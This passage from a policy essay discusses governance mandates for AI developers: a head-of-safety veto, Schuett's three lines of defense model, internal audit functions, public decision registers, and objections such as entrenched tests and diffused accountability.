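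An AI law could follow the drug rule on specifications and require the head of safety to approve the list of risks, the thresholds and any shortcut that excuses a model from testing. Each requirement would remove a way to bypass her veto, but it would also give her more control over research, and eventually she would be helping to run the activity she is supposed to monitor.

### Proposals for AI companies

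Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* proposes something milder than a veto. Responsibility for risk would begin with the leaders of individual research projects at a medium-sized research lab, and with the managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. It would then rise through middle managers to the executive in charge of research or product development. A chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, roughly as at an American bank. In the release dispute, the main benefit would be that a project leader who answers for hacking risk would have a reason to worry about the tests months before the launch date.

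In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 percent reported that their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. One survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. That is encouraging, though an audit could easily make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

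He also reports the criticism that risk staff may not realise they see only what the people they monitor choose to show them. An AI developer's safety team could have the same problem. Its evaluators could spend weeks testing one version of a model without knowing that researchers at the same company are using a stronger one.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that boards need internal audit to give them independent assurance that the company's precautions work, because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. He warns that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice.

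*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers what auditors should examine besides individual models, how much technical information they need, who should employ them and how often they should audit. Some of these choices conflict with each other. Outside auditors may be more independent, but each one is another person with access to the company's secrets.

Auditors would not decide the release dispute, because they would later have to check the decision. But between launches they might find that safety staff always get computing time last and so finish late. If the board fixed that, the next launch might not cause a dispute.

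*Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers publish a governance map and, for every release, a decision register. Developers could do this without a law or an agreement, and the paper notes that it would give competitors information about governance rather than capabilities. If the register included objections and what happened to them, it would supply the evidence that is missing for nearly every mandate in the table. However, staff might stop writing down their objections if they knew these would become public. A confidential register that the regulator could inspect might get more honest entries, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator.

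### Objections to a mandate

AI safety testing is a young discipline, so a law that lists specific tests could keep them in force long after researchers have abandoned them. A law that names who approves the tests carries less of this risk. Section 211.22 takes this second approach, which is how it has survived since 1978 while laboratory methods changed. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter also recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

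Naming the decision-maker also affects the science, however. If evaluators control the decision, researchers with a better approach have to persuade the people whose methods it would replace. The law could require the head of safety to give written reasons for rejecting a proposed test, and could let research staff appeal to a board committee.

A mandate might also give power to the wrong experts. Some research on banks suggests that chief risk officers encouraged risky trading, and critics of the three lines model complain that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge the people they monitor. At an AI developer, the person who best understands why a model is dangerous may well work in research. But the head of safety can tell that a model's testing is unfinished without knowing how to build one.

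Her mistakes may also be easier to correct. If she wrongly holds back a model, the company can launch it the next month, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a model it wrongly released. Delay has drawbacks too, since a model that is good at hacking can also help defenders find weaknesses in their systems. One compromise would be a veto that expires after 30 days unless she renews it with new reasons. This would give her time to finish the tests and give the research staff a date by which she had to respond to them.

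The last worry is that product staff will take less care once somebody else has to approve their work. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines model, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and a similar worry is that appointing a CRO made other bankers less careful. The best reply is that the American companies Bamberger and Mulligan studied had powerful privacy officers and also held senior business managers accountable for setting and meeting privacy objectives. So the two arrangements can coexist, at least in companies that others in the field admired.

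An AI law could do the same by making the head of product responsible for delivering a model in time for testing, perhaps with a personal penalty for ignoring that duty. In the release dispute, she would then have to explain why she had scheduled the launch before the end of the tests.
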